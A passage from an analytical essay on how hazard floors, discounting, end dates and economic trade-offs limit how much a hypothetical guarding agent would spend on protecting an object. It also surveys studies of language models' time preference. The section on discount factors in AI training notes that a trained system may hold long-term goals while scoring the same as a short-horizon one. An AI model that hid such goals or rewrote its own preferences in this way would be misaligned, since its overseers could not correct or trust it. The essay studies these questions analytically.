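Dangers that the agent can't reduce limit the value of reducing the others. The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring this background risk. He reworked a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which considered a $250 billion programme that would permanently reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, with ten billion people alive at any time. One of their estimates put the cost at $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000, because many of the people saved from a pandemic, and their descendants, would be lost to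 another catastrophe. If the programme reduced biological risk for only one century, the cost would be $35,000 to $100,000. At a total risk of 1% a century, the permanent programme would again cost $18 to $50 for each year of life.

For the year-counting agent, a hazard floor works in the same way. Let m be the floor and g the rest of the hazard, which the agent can reduce. The object's expected duration is

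1/(g + m)

which can never exceed 1/m. If m is one in a million a year, the agent can't expect more than a million years however much it spends.

| Reducible hazard g per year | Expected years, no floor | Expected years, floor of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,901 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 909,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 999,000 |

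While g is far above the floor, each halving of g nearly doubles the expected duration. When g is far below the floor, further halvings add almost nothing, and the year-counting agent is in much the same position as a fixed-date agent with T set at 1/m. A guarding agent will therefore keep spending resources to lower the risk, however safe the object already is, only if its goal counts years and it can still make a real difference to the total hazard, or thinks it might.

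### When the expected number of years is infinite

A hazard floor also keeps the year-counting agent's sums finite. Muñoz Morán proved that the expected value of the future is finite if the risk settles at some level above zero and the world's yearly value is constant, grows like a power of time, or levels off at a maximum. One commenter objected that such a floor can be a very strong assumption. In some scenarios, Muñoz Morán's model defaults to a long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives civilisation about a 1 in 10^43 chance of lasting another million years. The commenter thought this practically assumed that long-lived advanced civilisations are impossible.

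If the agent can make the cumulative hazard finite, the object has some chance of lasting forever, so the expected number of years it lasts is infinite. That expected number can also be infinite when loss is certain, as it was for the agent unsure of its own hazard. This resembles the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite even though every game ends with a finite one.

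Infinite values make it hard to compare plans. Suppose one plan gives an object a 99% chance of lasting forever and another gives it a 1% chance. The expected number of years is infinite for both, so an agent that looks only at this number has no reason to prefer the first plan or to improve either one. The year-counting agent can therefore lose its motive for further protection once the object has some chance of lasting forever, which is when the forever agent gains one.

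The agent could instead compare the expected number of years each plan gives up to a certain date, and choose the plan that stays ahead as that date moves further into the future. The 99% plan wins easily on this test. But the test ignores how the plans compare at earlier dates, however long the other plan is ahead. In the earlier choice between a constant risk of one in a billion a year and a risk of 1/(t + 1)^2 in year t, the constant risk gives more expected years up to any date within about 1.6 billion years. The falling risk is ahead at every later date, so the agent would have to choose it despite the high risk of loss in the first year.

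An agent that counts years faces a further problem if it thinks an infinite payoff is possible. A one in a trillion chance of infinitely many years has a higher expected value than the certainty of any finite number. An agent that took this literally would put all its resources into the most promising route to permanence, however unlikely that route was to work. Thorstad considers this kind of fanaticism a reason for caution about infinite values. He adds that humans can only ever reach a finite amount of space, which may rule such values out, and that decision theorists haven't settled how to handle them.

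The fixed-date and forever agents avoid the problem because their prospects are probabilities, which can't be higher than 1. A year-counting agent can avoid it by giving less weight to later years, if the weights add up to a finite total.

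## Does discounting the future end the drive?

The usual way to give later years less weight is to choose a constant *discount rate*, ρ, and multiply the value of a year of the statue's existence t years from now by e^(−ρt). At 1% a year, a year of existence 100 years from now counts 37% as much as a year today, and a year 1,000 years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much. The rate represents *pure time preference*, which means valuing something less only because it comes later, not because it may never come.

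### What the last reductions in risk are worth

Let v be the value of each year the statue stands, before discounting, and let h be a constant hazard rate. Each short interval dt adds v × dt, multiplied by the discount e^(−ρt) and by the chance e^(−ht) that the statue is still there. Over all time this comes to

V = ∫ v e^(−ρt) e^(−ht) dt = v/(ρ + h)

The table gives V for v = 1.

| Hazard per year | No discounting | ρ = 0.1% a year | ρ = 1% a year |
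|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90.9 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 90.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 909 | 99.0 |
| Zero | infinite | 1,000 | 100 |

Without discounting, each tenfold cut in the hazard adds more to V than the one before. With a discount rate of 1%, the cut from 1% to 0.1% adds about 41, the next cut, to 0.01%, adds 8, and removing the remaining hazard adds only 1. V can never exceed v/ρ, which is 100 here.

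The discount rate enters the formula the same way a hazard floor does. An agent that discounts at 1% a year therefore values protection as much as a patient agent would if the statue also faced a 1% yearly risk that nothing could remove.

Even with discounting, further protection always has some value. Removing a hazard h adds vh/(ρ(ρ + h)) to V. At ρ = 1% and a hazard of one in a million a year, this is about 0.01v, or just under four days of the statue's existence. At one in a billion, it is about five minutes. An agent with no other use for its resources would still spend them for those five minutes. Discounting alone therefore doesn't defeat the argument from repeated risk, but it makes the fifth premise, that the resources have no better use, much harder to satisfy.

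Discounting has an even clearer effect on temporary protection. For a patient agent, halving the hazard for one year is worth half a year of existence, or 0.5v, however safe the statue already is. For an agent that discounts at 1%, it is worth 0.25v at a hazard of 1%, 0.045v at 0.1% and 0.005v at 0.01%. The most this agent would pay for a year of night guards therefore falls toward zero as the statue becomes safer.

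Discounting doesn't change the probability of survival, because the discount rate ρ doesn't appear in S(t). Impatience makes a guard care less about a future loss without making that loss any less likely.

The limit v/ρ also assumes that a year of existence is always worth the same. If the yearly value grows at a rate g, V becomes v/(ρ + h − g), as long as g is less than ρ + h. An agent that discounts at 1% while the yearly value grows at 0.9% values its future the same as one that discounts a constant yearly value at 0.1%. If the yearly value grew at 1% or more forever, V would have no upper limit.

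### Impatience and the chance of not surviving

People also discount the future because they may not live to see it. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, kept this reason separate from impatience. His model multiplies the enjoyment a person expects at each age by two factors, one for the probability of being alive and one for time preference. The formula for V also has two factors, e^(−ht) for survival and e^(−ρt) for time preference. Either factor can appear without the other. For example, *On Uncertain Lifetimes* studies a consumer who discounts future enjoyment only by the chance of being alive.

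The best-known example in public policy is the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that the British government published in 2006. It discounted the welfare of future generations at 0.1% a year, only because humanity might go extinct. This rate, which economists call a rate of pure time preference, is therefore a hazard rate. It implies that humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving each century.

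A discount rate based only on the hazard is no objection to the argument from repeated risk, because an agent that lowers the hazard also lowers the rate. Suppose each year is worth v, and an agent has no pure time preference and discounts only for a hazard of 0.1% a year. The future is then worth 1,000v, and halving the hazard raises that to 2,000v. If the agent mistook its 0.1% discount rate for a fixed time preference and then allowed for the hazard as well, it would count the same danger twice. It would value the future at 500v and think that halving the hazard added 167v instead of 1,000v.

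Yaari's consumer can't enjoy anything after dying, but a statue can outlast the agent guarding it. If the agent cares about the statue itself, it has no reason to discount the years after its own destruction, except to the extent that the statue would be in more danger without it.

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) add a third source of discounting, a change in the standard people use to measure value. Inflation, for example, makes a fixed sum of money worth less each year, and in a growing population a fixed number of offspring is a shrinking share of the total. Neither gives an agent a reason to care less whether a statue stands in the year 3000. Of the three sources, only impatience limits the value of safety in the way the formula describes.

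### When the discount rate is uncertain

The limit v/ρ depends on the agent being sure of its discount rate. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) showed how much uncertainty affects the interest rate that governments should use for projects lasting centuries, such as limiting climate change, when nobody knows what return investments will earn that far ahead.

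Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% or 5% a year forever, with equal probability. Weitzman pointed out that we should average the *discount factors*, the present values of one dollar received at a given date, rather than the rates. For a date 100 years away, the factor is 0.37 at 1% and 0.007 at 5%, so the average is about 0.19. Discounting at the average rate, 3%, would give 0.05. At 400 years, the averaged factor is about 1,500 times larger than the factor at a constant 3%.

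The 5% case has almost no effect on the average at distant dates because compounding has reduced its discount factor to nearly zero. The discount rate for the next small delay therefore falls with time, from 3% at the start to 2.6% after ten years, 1.5% after 50 and 1.07% after 100. Weitzman proved that this rate always tends to the lowest rate with positive probability, as long as each possible rate converges to a limit. The same mathematics applies to an agent unsure of its hazard.

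The result requires rates that stay high or low for a long time. If high and low years came at random, every possible future would contain a similar mixture, and no persistently low rate would dominate the average. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how much persistent uncertainty raises the value of distant benefits. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues report in *Declining Discount Rates* (2014) that the UK and France have adopted official discount rates that decline with time.

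Weitzman's 1998 paper is mostly about returns on capital, but he later applied similar reasoning to the rate of pure time preference. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, he showed that if this rate is uncertain and might be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected discounted harm from climate change can approach infinity, even if such low rates are extremely unlikely.

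A guarding agent could be in a similar position. Suppose it is 99% confident that its goal calls for discounting at 1% a year, and thinks there is a 1% chance that its goal calls for no discounting. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, the expected value of the future is about 198v, and slightly more than half of that comes from the 1% chance. Cutting the hazard to one in a million a year raises the expected value to about 10,100v. If the agent had been certain of the 1% discount rate, the same cut would have added less than 1v.

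This calculation assumes that the agent gives the coming year the same value v under both versions of its goal. The agent could instead scale the versions so that neither could dominate the other, and the 1% discount rate would then keep most of its influence. There is no agreed way to compare value between the versions. But a designer who relies on discounting to limit an agent's spending needs the agent to be nearly certain of its discount rate, or to handle its uncertainty in a way that doesn't let the version with the lowest rate dominate.

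### Which agents would change their own time preference?

With a constant discount rate, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them. Psychologists often find that people instead discount along a *hyperbolic* curve, such as a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for something t years away. The discount rate at t is then k/(1 + kt), which falls as t grows.

Hyperbolic discounting puts no upper limit on the value of safety, because its weights, 1/(1 + kt), add up to infinity. With k = 1%, the future is worth about 60v at a hazard of 1% a year, 201v at 0.1% and 408v at 0.01%. Each further tenfold cut in the hazard adds roughly another 230v.

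But a hyperbolic agent may not carry out its own plans. Suppose k is 10%, and a sea wall costs 10 units in the year the agent builds it and brings a benefit of 15 units ten years later. If the agent built the wall today, the benefit would count for only 7.5, less than the cost, so it decides not to. If it plans to build the wall in 20 years, the cost counts for 3.3 and the benefit for 3.75, so the plan looks worthwhile. But when the 20 years are up, the agent faces the original choice again and puts off the wall. It could keep planning to build the wall and putting it off forever.

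An agent that foresaw this would want to bind its future self, perhaps by rewriting its own time preference. It would fix the weights it now gives to each future date, rather than adopt a constant rate, so that its later decisions matched its present plans. With k = 10%, the discount rate in its decisions would fall to 5% after ten years, 0.9% after a century and 0.1% after a thousand years. A hyperbolic agent that can modify itself therefore has a reason to become steadily more patient, and the argument from repeated risk would apply to it more strongly over time.

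An agent may instead have the same discount curve because it doesn't know its hazard rate. If it survives 20 years, it lowers its estimate of that rate, so a benefit ten years away then counts for 11.25 units instead of 7.5, and it builds the wall as planned.

The agent with a constant discount rate has no reason to change it, at least by its own standards. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows in proportion to the time spent waiting. An agent that discounts at 5% a year should collect it after 20 years, while one that discounts at 1% should wait 100 years and get five times as much. They conclude that an agent whose discounting is psychological benefits from reducing it. This is true if we compare the sizes of the rewards, but the 5% agent now values 100 units in 100 years at 0.67 and 20 units in 20 years at 7.4. If it made itself more patient, it would later pass up the reward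 it now values at 7.4 to wait for the one it now values at 0.67, so it would rather stay as it is.

The same goes for a guarding agent that discounts at 1%. A more patient successor would spend resources on dangers thousands of years away, which the present agent regards as mostly a waste. Constant discounting could therefore survive in an agent able to rewrite itself, if the discounting was part of the agent's goal from the start.

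### A fixed end date

An agent could also care about the statue fully until some date and not at all afterwards. Such a cutoff limits the value of safety much more sharply than discounting does. With T years left before the cutoff and a very small hazard h, removing the hazard is worth about vhT²/2.

For an agent whose concern ends in 50 years, removing a hazard of one in a million a year is worth about 11 hours of the statue's existence. That value falls to 26 minutes with ten years left and 16 seconds with one year left, so the motive fades as the end date approaches. For an agent that discounts at 1% a year, removing the hazard is worth just under four days, both at the start and half a century later. This agent always has the same endless future ahead of it, so its motive stays at the same low level forever.

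An end date also gives later years no weight, however valuable they become. Under discounting, a large enough payoff in the distant future can still outweigh one today.

Uncertainty can also cancel the effect of an end date. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that its task ends in 50 years, but thinks there is a 1% chance it was told to protect the statue forever. If the hazard is one in a million per year, the endless version of the task contributes about 10,000v to the expected value of the future, and the 50-year version contributes about 50v. The agent would then plan mainly for the version it thinks is unlikely. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the end date unambiguous.

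### The discount factor in AI training

Some AI systems do have a discount rate built into their training. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that lead to higher reward. The designer usually picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and training aims to maximise

r_0 + γ × r_1 + γ² × r_2 + …

where r_n is the reward n steps from now. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so engineers speak of an effective horizon of about 100 steps. This isn't a cut-off. A reward 100 steps away still counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts 0.004% as much. For a system that acts ten times a second, 100 steps last ten seconds, while for one that acts once a day, they last more than three months.

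Tannira and Bettencourt note that designers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience. Discounting also has the same mathematical effect as a hazard. For example, maximising reward with γ = 0.99 is equivalent to maximising undiscounted reward in a task that has a 1% chance of ending after each step.

A trained system needn't adopt this discount factor as part of its own goals. Training uses γ to score behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. If each training task lasts 100 steps, a system that cares only about the next 100 steps might act identically to one that wants to bring about something centuries from now and expects good scores to help it do so. Their scores would then be the same and wouldn't lead training to favour either system. Conversely, a system trained without discounting might still care only about its current task.

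Evolution offers a rough comparison. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, evolutionary theory predicts that animals should discount future reproduction for their risk of death and for population growth. But discount rates based on the risk of death alone would be ten to a hundred times lower than the rates researchers observe in humans and animals. Other pressures may explain the gap, such as the chance that a reward disappears before the animal can collect it. Even so, it is risky to infer an agent's patience from a single parameter of the process that shaped it.

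Developers could try to train for short horizons. If γ is zero, training reinforces each action only for its immediate reward, not for later payoffs. A human overseer could still reward an action for looking useful in the long run, which would let the system follow long plans that the overseer understood. Training this way should make the system less likely to learn to prepare long-term schemes of its own. But it can't guarantee that the system's goals are short-term, for the same reason that γ = 0.99 can't guarantee a horizon of 100 steps.

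Short horizons can also hurt performance. Tannira and Bettencourt point to recent work in which a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) greatly improved performance on complex tasks. They treat this as a reduction in discounting. Developers who want systems that can finish long projects will have a reason to make them discount the future less.

### How patient are language models?

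Researchers have tried to measure time preference in language models by giving them choices between money now and more money later. An early study, *LLM economicus?* (2024), used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than humans do. Later studies have mostly found that models discount less steeply than humans.

*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and repeated each question 20 times. The models' choices implied interest rates from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most models were fairly consistent. When the researchers told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted, those models' choices matched it at least 94% of the time.

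These rates may not reflect impatience. Money received today can earn interest, so a perfectly patient adviser should still prefer $100 now to $101 in a year. A model that gave sensible financial advice would produce a rate in this range whether or not it placed any value on the future for its own sake.

Several of the other studies use a hyperbolic curve. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and the fit improved as models got larger. If a guarding agent discounted this way over very long periods, there would be no upper limit on how much it valued safety. But delays of up to five years can't show how much weight a model would give to an event 10,000 years away.

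The Kirby questionnaire, a common test of discounting, has 27 choices such as $80 today or $85 in 157 days. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) explains that the test is scored by assuming that a sum A after D days has a present value of A/(1 + kD), and estimating k from a person's choices. Anyone whose k is above about 0.0004 would take the $80. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) reported values of k below 0.005 for language models, between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013.

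In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 times under each of five conditions. Without added pressure, the median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. At those values, a dollar paid in a year is worth between 90 and 31 cents today.

The models' discount rate, k, depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When Ozer and Nti started a fresh conversation by telling a model to imagine it was under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold on average. When they added the same sentence after the model had already answered the questions once, k rose 12.6-fold. They think the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. In a pilot test, the Qwen model chose to wait in all 27 cases, with the explanation that an AI has no "subjective time preference". After the follow-up,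 it chose the immediate money in 21 of the 27.

Other studies have found models that barely respond to instructions about time, or whose choices follow no clear pattern. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then offered them small sums over a few weeks. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted strongly in the instructed direction, and some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't change their willingness to wait with the reward and the delay in the way any standard theory of discounting predicts.

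It is also unclear whether questionnaires predict what models do in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to standard questionnaires with their choices in three games about shared resources, and found that the answers didn't consistently predict the choices. Those questionnaires were about fairness and the environment, but one about money and delay could have the same weakness.

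An end date might be easier for a model to follow than a discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested end dates, by offering 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline by which the money had to be useful. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models in this group used a crude rule that failed for longer deadlines.

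Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change Qwen3-4B's time preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern pushed it toward short-term answers. Stronger interventions made its writing worse. The method might eventually help developers limit how far ahead a system looks, but so far it has only changed a small model's answers to questions, and nobody has shown that it would restrain an agent guarding something over a long period.

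## How much would an agent with other uses for its resources pay?

Discounting reduces the value of further protection, but never to zero, so an agent with no other use for its resources would keep adding more. An agent with other uses for them stops once the resources needed for the next unit of protection are worth more than the loss it would prevent. Dutch planners had to find that stopping point for sea dikes.

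### The height of a dike

In 1953, a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The government set up the Delta Committee to plan new defences, and David van Dantzig, a mathematician working for the committee, calculated how high the dikes should be. He published his method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

In the simplest version, the agent raises a dike by x metres at a cost of k per metre. Each flood causes a loss L, and the hazard rate for floods is

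h = h0 × e^(−αx)

This is the exponential formula from the discussion of security stocks, with α now measuring how effective each unit is. The expected loss is hL every year. Discounted at a rate ρ, all these yearly losses together are worth hL/ρ today, so the total cost is

kx + h0 × e^(−αx) × L/ρ

Adding a little height costs k per metre and reduces expected losses by αhL/ρ per metre. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives the best hazard:

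h* = ρk/(αL)

If the hazard is already lower than this, the agent should leave the dike alone.

Suppose a metre of dike costs €100 million and cuts the hazard tenfold, so that α is about 2.3.

| Discount rate | Best hazard, loss of €10 billion | Best hazard, loss of €100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 5,800 a year | 1 in 58,000 a year |
| 1% | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 230,000 a year |
| 0.1% | 1 in 230,000 a year | 1 in 2.3 million a year |

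The best hazard is positive whenever ρ is positive, but it tends to zero as ρ does. It is also inversely proportional to the loss, so a loss ten times as large justifies cutting the hazard to a tenth, which takes only one more metre of dike.

If each metre also costs m a year to maintain, the best hazard becomes (ρk + m)/(αL), which stays positive even for a perfectly patient agent (ρ = 0). Such an agent stops building once another metre would cost more to maintain each year than it would save in flood damage.

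The Dutch standards that followed were strictest where a flood would do the most harm. In central Holland, sea defences had to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The figure was 1 in 4,000 for some less populous coasts and 1 in 1,250 along many rivers. By the time the Netherlands revised these standards in 2017, far more people and property lay behind the dikes. The new rules limit the yearly chance of a flood itself, mostly to between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 depending on the stretch of dike. They also set a goal that by 2050 no one living behind the dikes will have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year.

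### When the loss is final

After a flood, people can drain the land, repair the dike and go on living there. The argument from repeated risk concerns a loss that nobody can repair. L then has to cover the object's whole future, which for a constant yearly value v is close to v/ρ when the hazard is small. Substituting this into the dike formula gives

h* ≈ ρ²k/(αv)

Patience now lowers the best hazard in two ways. Halving the discount rate halves the yearly cost of tying up money in protection and doubles the value of what the agent could lose, so the best hazard falls to a quarter of its previous level.

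Suppose an agent has an income of 100 units a year, which ends if disaster strikes. It can spend each unit on protection or enjoy it, and every unit it enjoys has the same value. The agent chooses its yearly protection spending s to maximize (100 − s)/(ρ + h). In the second column of the table, the hazard h is 1% a year without protection, and each unit spent divides it by ten. In the last column, the hazard follows a power law. It is 1% a year with one unit of spending and halves each time spending doubles.

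| Discount rate | Best spending, exponential protection | Hazard that remains | Best spending, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 units | 1 in 4,500 a year | 4.3 units |
| 1% | 2.3 units | 1 in 22,000 a year | 9.0 units |
| 0.1% | 3.3 units | 1 in 220,000 a year | 23 units |
| One in a million | 6.3 units | 1 in 215 million a year | 49.9 units |
| Zero | 99.6 units | effectively zero | 50 units |

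With exponential protection, an agent that doesn't discount at all spends almost all its income on protection. A discount rate of one in a million a year cuts that spending to about 6% of income, and so does a hazard floor of one in a million. The extreme result in the bottom row therefore requires both an agent that doesn't discount and protection that can remove every danger.

With a power law, a tiny discount rate or floor makes much less difference. The agent spends about half its income on protection with or without one.

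### Stakes that grow

So far the stakes have stayed constant. Suppose instead that the loss from a flood grows at a rate g, so that L(t) = L(0) × e^(gt), while the cost of a metre of dike stays the same. The agent can add height whenever it likes. If it postpones the next metre for a year, it saves ρk in interest but accepts αhL(t) in extra expected losses. The two are equal when

h*(t) = ρk/(αL(t))

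so the best hazard falls exponentially, at the rate g. Its total over all time is h*(0)/g, which is finite. In the €10 billion example with a 4% discount rate, growth of 2% a year gives a total of 0.0087. The chance that a flood ever happens is then only about 0.9%, although the agent discounts the future and never spends more on safety than the formula recommends. It would have to raise the dike by about 9 millimetres a year forever.

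When floods can recur, this works at any positive discount rate ρ, even if the stakes grow faster than ρ. If the agent had to choose one height for all time, the stakes would have to grow more slowly than ρ, because otherwise the discounted losses would be infinite at every height. The same condition applies to a final loss once the hazard is small, because L is then the discounted value of a growing future.

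The result also requires the stakes to grow faster than the cost of protection. If the price of a metre of dike rises as fast as the value of the land behind it, the optimal hazard never falls.

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, gave a reason to expect the stakes to grow faster. As people get richer, another meal or television adds less and less to their lives. Another year of life lets them enjoy everything they have for longer, so it doesn't lose value in the same way. Richer people should therefore spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. In the United States, health spending rose from about 5% of national income in 1950 to about 15% in 2000, and Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share would probably exceed 30% by the middle of this century.

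Economists often use a number η to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. Doubling a person's consumption C divides the value of one more unit by 2^η. If η is 2 and life is only just worth living at C = 1, then a year of life is worth C − 1 times a year's consumption. Someone at C = 5 would value a year of life at four times their annual consumption. If their consumption rose tenfold, they would value it at 49 times their new annual consumption.

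The same effect can lead an agent to protect an object more as the agent gets richer, even if the object's value to it never changes. A richer agent gives up less by spending a fixed sum, so the statue's worth in money grows in proportion to C^η. With exponential protection at a fixed price, the best hazard falls in proportion to C^(−η). If the agent's consumption grows exponentially, any positive η therefore makes the hazard fall exponentially.

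Aschenbrenner applied the idea to civilisation as a whole in *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress. He argued that people value life more as they become richer and so shift resources from consumption to safety.

### A planner that gets richer

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that earlier studies of technological risk assumed stopping progress would be perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, they argue, further progress can also reduce risk, either by providing technical solutions or by making people willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and could easily be high.

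Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out the second mechanism in detail in their December 2024 version. Technology A sets the most that civilisation could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g. A planner decides what share x of this to consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning dangerous activities or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

h = c × A^a × x^b

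where c is a constant. With a above zero, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. With b above a, the planner can make the world safer by holding consumption steady and devoting all further gains to safety.

The planner maximises the discounted value of consumption for as long as civilisation survives. At first, people are poor, so each extra unit of consumption is worth a lot and the future has little value. The planner therefore gives up no consumption to reduce the hazard, and the hazard rises. Later, giving up some consumption becomes worthwhile, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

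In their main example, g and ρ are both 2% a year, η is 1.5, a is 1, b is 2, and today's hazard is 0.1% a year. With these values, the hazard rises for about 25 years and then declines, and civilisation has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

Whether the planner's hazard falls fast enough depends on η. Consuming 1% more brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−η), but it also raises the hazard by b%. The expected loss from that increase is b% of the hazard multiplied by the value of the future, and the best policy keeps the benefit and the loss equal. If η is above 1, the value of the future approaches a fixed limit, so the hazard has to fall exponentially as consumption grows. If η is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit does, and the hazard levels off above zero. If η equals 1, the hazard falls like 1/t, which is just too slow to pass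 the convergence test.

The table uses the same a, b, g and ρ as their main example.

| η | Hazard in the long run | Yearly fall in the share consumed | Can civilisation last forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | 1.33% | Yes |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | 1.2% | Yes |
| 1 | Falls like 1/t | 1% | No |
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 1% | No |

The condition that η exceeds 1 doesn't involve the discount rate. A less patient planner accepts a higher hazard at each date in the long run, but that hazard still falls exponentially. Discounting therefore doesn't prevent a planner with good enough options from giving civilisation a chance of lasting forever.

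In every row, the planner eventually gives up nearly all the consumption it could have. At η = 1.5, after 500 years of the long-run decline, the share it consumes is about 0.25% of what it was when the decline began. Its consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks. The planner has other uses for its resources, but as it becomes richer, it gains less and less from spending another unit on them. In the bottom row, it gives up almost as much and still faces certain loss.

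These huge sacrifices depend heavily on b. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade could cut the decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.75%. That is a reduction of about 5% for less than 0.1% of world consumption, which implies that b is at least 87. With b = 87 and the other numbers unchanged, the hazard eventually falls by nearly 1% a year, while the share consumed falls by only 0.034% a year. After 500 years at that rate, the planner would still consume 84% of its original share. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the estimate can't show whether b stays constant. It may not, because the first safety measures are probably the cheapest.

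Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat η above 1 as the main case because it fits many estimates of how people value consumption, but an AI might have quite different tastes. If its other goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, and each paperclip mattered as much as the last, η would be zero. With the numbers in the table, the best hazard approaches 1% a year as η approaches zero. An AI whose other goals were easy to satisfy would behave more like a planner with a high η and shift more of its resources to protection as it grew.

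### Where the rise and fall breaks down

If b is no greater than a, the planner can't reduce the hazard over time without reducing consumption. Catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

Slow growth can also make loss certain. If technology grows as a power of time, t^n, instead of exponentially, the planner gets richer too slowly unless n is large enough, which means above 5 with the numbers from the main example. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and loss is certain.

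In a more general version with other hazard functions, the hazard may be so hard to control that the best policy keeps consumption below some limit. Extra consumption then keeps some of its value, and under some further conditions the planner never drives the hazard to zero.

All of this assumes a planner that makes the best choice at every date. Real governments may not. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. If policy doesn't respond to new dangers, faster growth can turn a finite cumulative hazard into an infinite one, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example with a fixed safety policy.

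The danger may also come from developing technologies rather than from having them. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage on this from the December 2025 version. Stopping progress permanently can reduce this transition risk by preventing advanced experiments. Merely running the same experiments earlier leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. But if running more experiments at once raises the danger disproportionately, faster growth adds to the risk. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but remains positive as long as existing technology poses any risk.

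Even where faster growth helps, the benefit may be small. In the main example from 2024, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### Disputes over the hazard function

In Aschenbrenner's original model, which he drafted in 2019 and revised in 2020, the hazard rises as a power of total consumption and falls as a power of the resources devoted to safety. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with input from Trammell, objects that there is little evidence for this form and stresses that the two exponents largely determine whether civilisation can survive in the long run. Aschenbrenner warned in the abstract of the 2019 draft that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if a larger economy adds a lot to the risk and research quickly becomes less productive.

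Whether growth is dangerous at all depends on the form chosen. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, growth in an earlier model by Jones is not itself dangerous, but it is less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors. In Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy is more dangerous each year, but faster growth may still be worthwhile if it makes society rich enough to invest heavily in safety sooner.

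The later version partly answers Thorstad's objection and also lets risk depend on how fast technology changes, an idea raised in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*. But nobody has measured how the risk of extinction responds to safety spending over a wide range, so the conclusion that the hazard falls exponentially still depends on an assumption about that response.

Shulman raised a different problem when Aschenbrenner posted *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). The paper's model has one decision-maker choosing for everyone, while real countries may each hope that others will pay for safety. A single guarding agent wouldn't have this problem, so the model may describe such an agent better than it describes humanity.

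### How much to spend on AI risk

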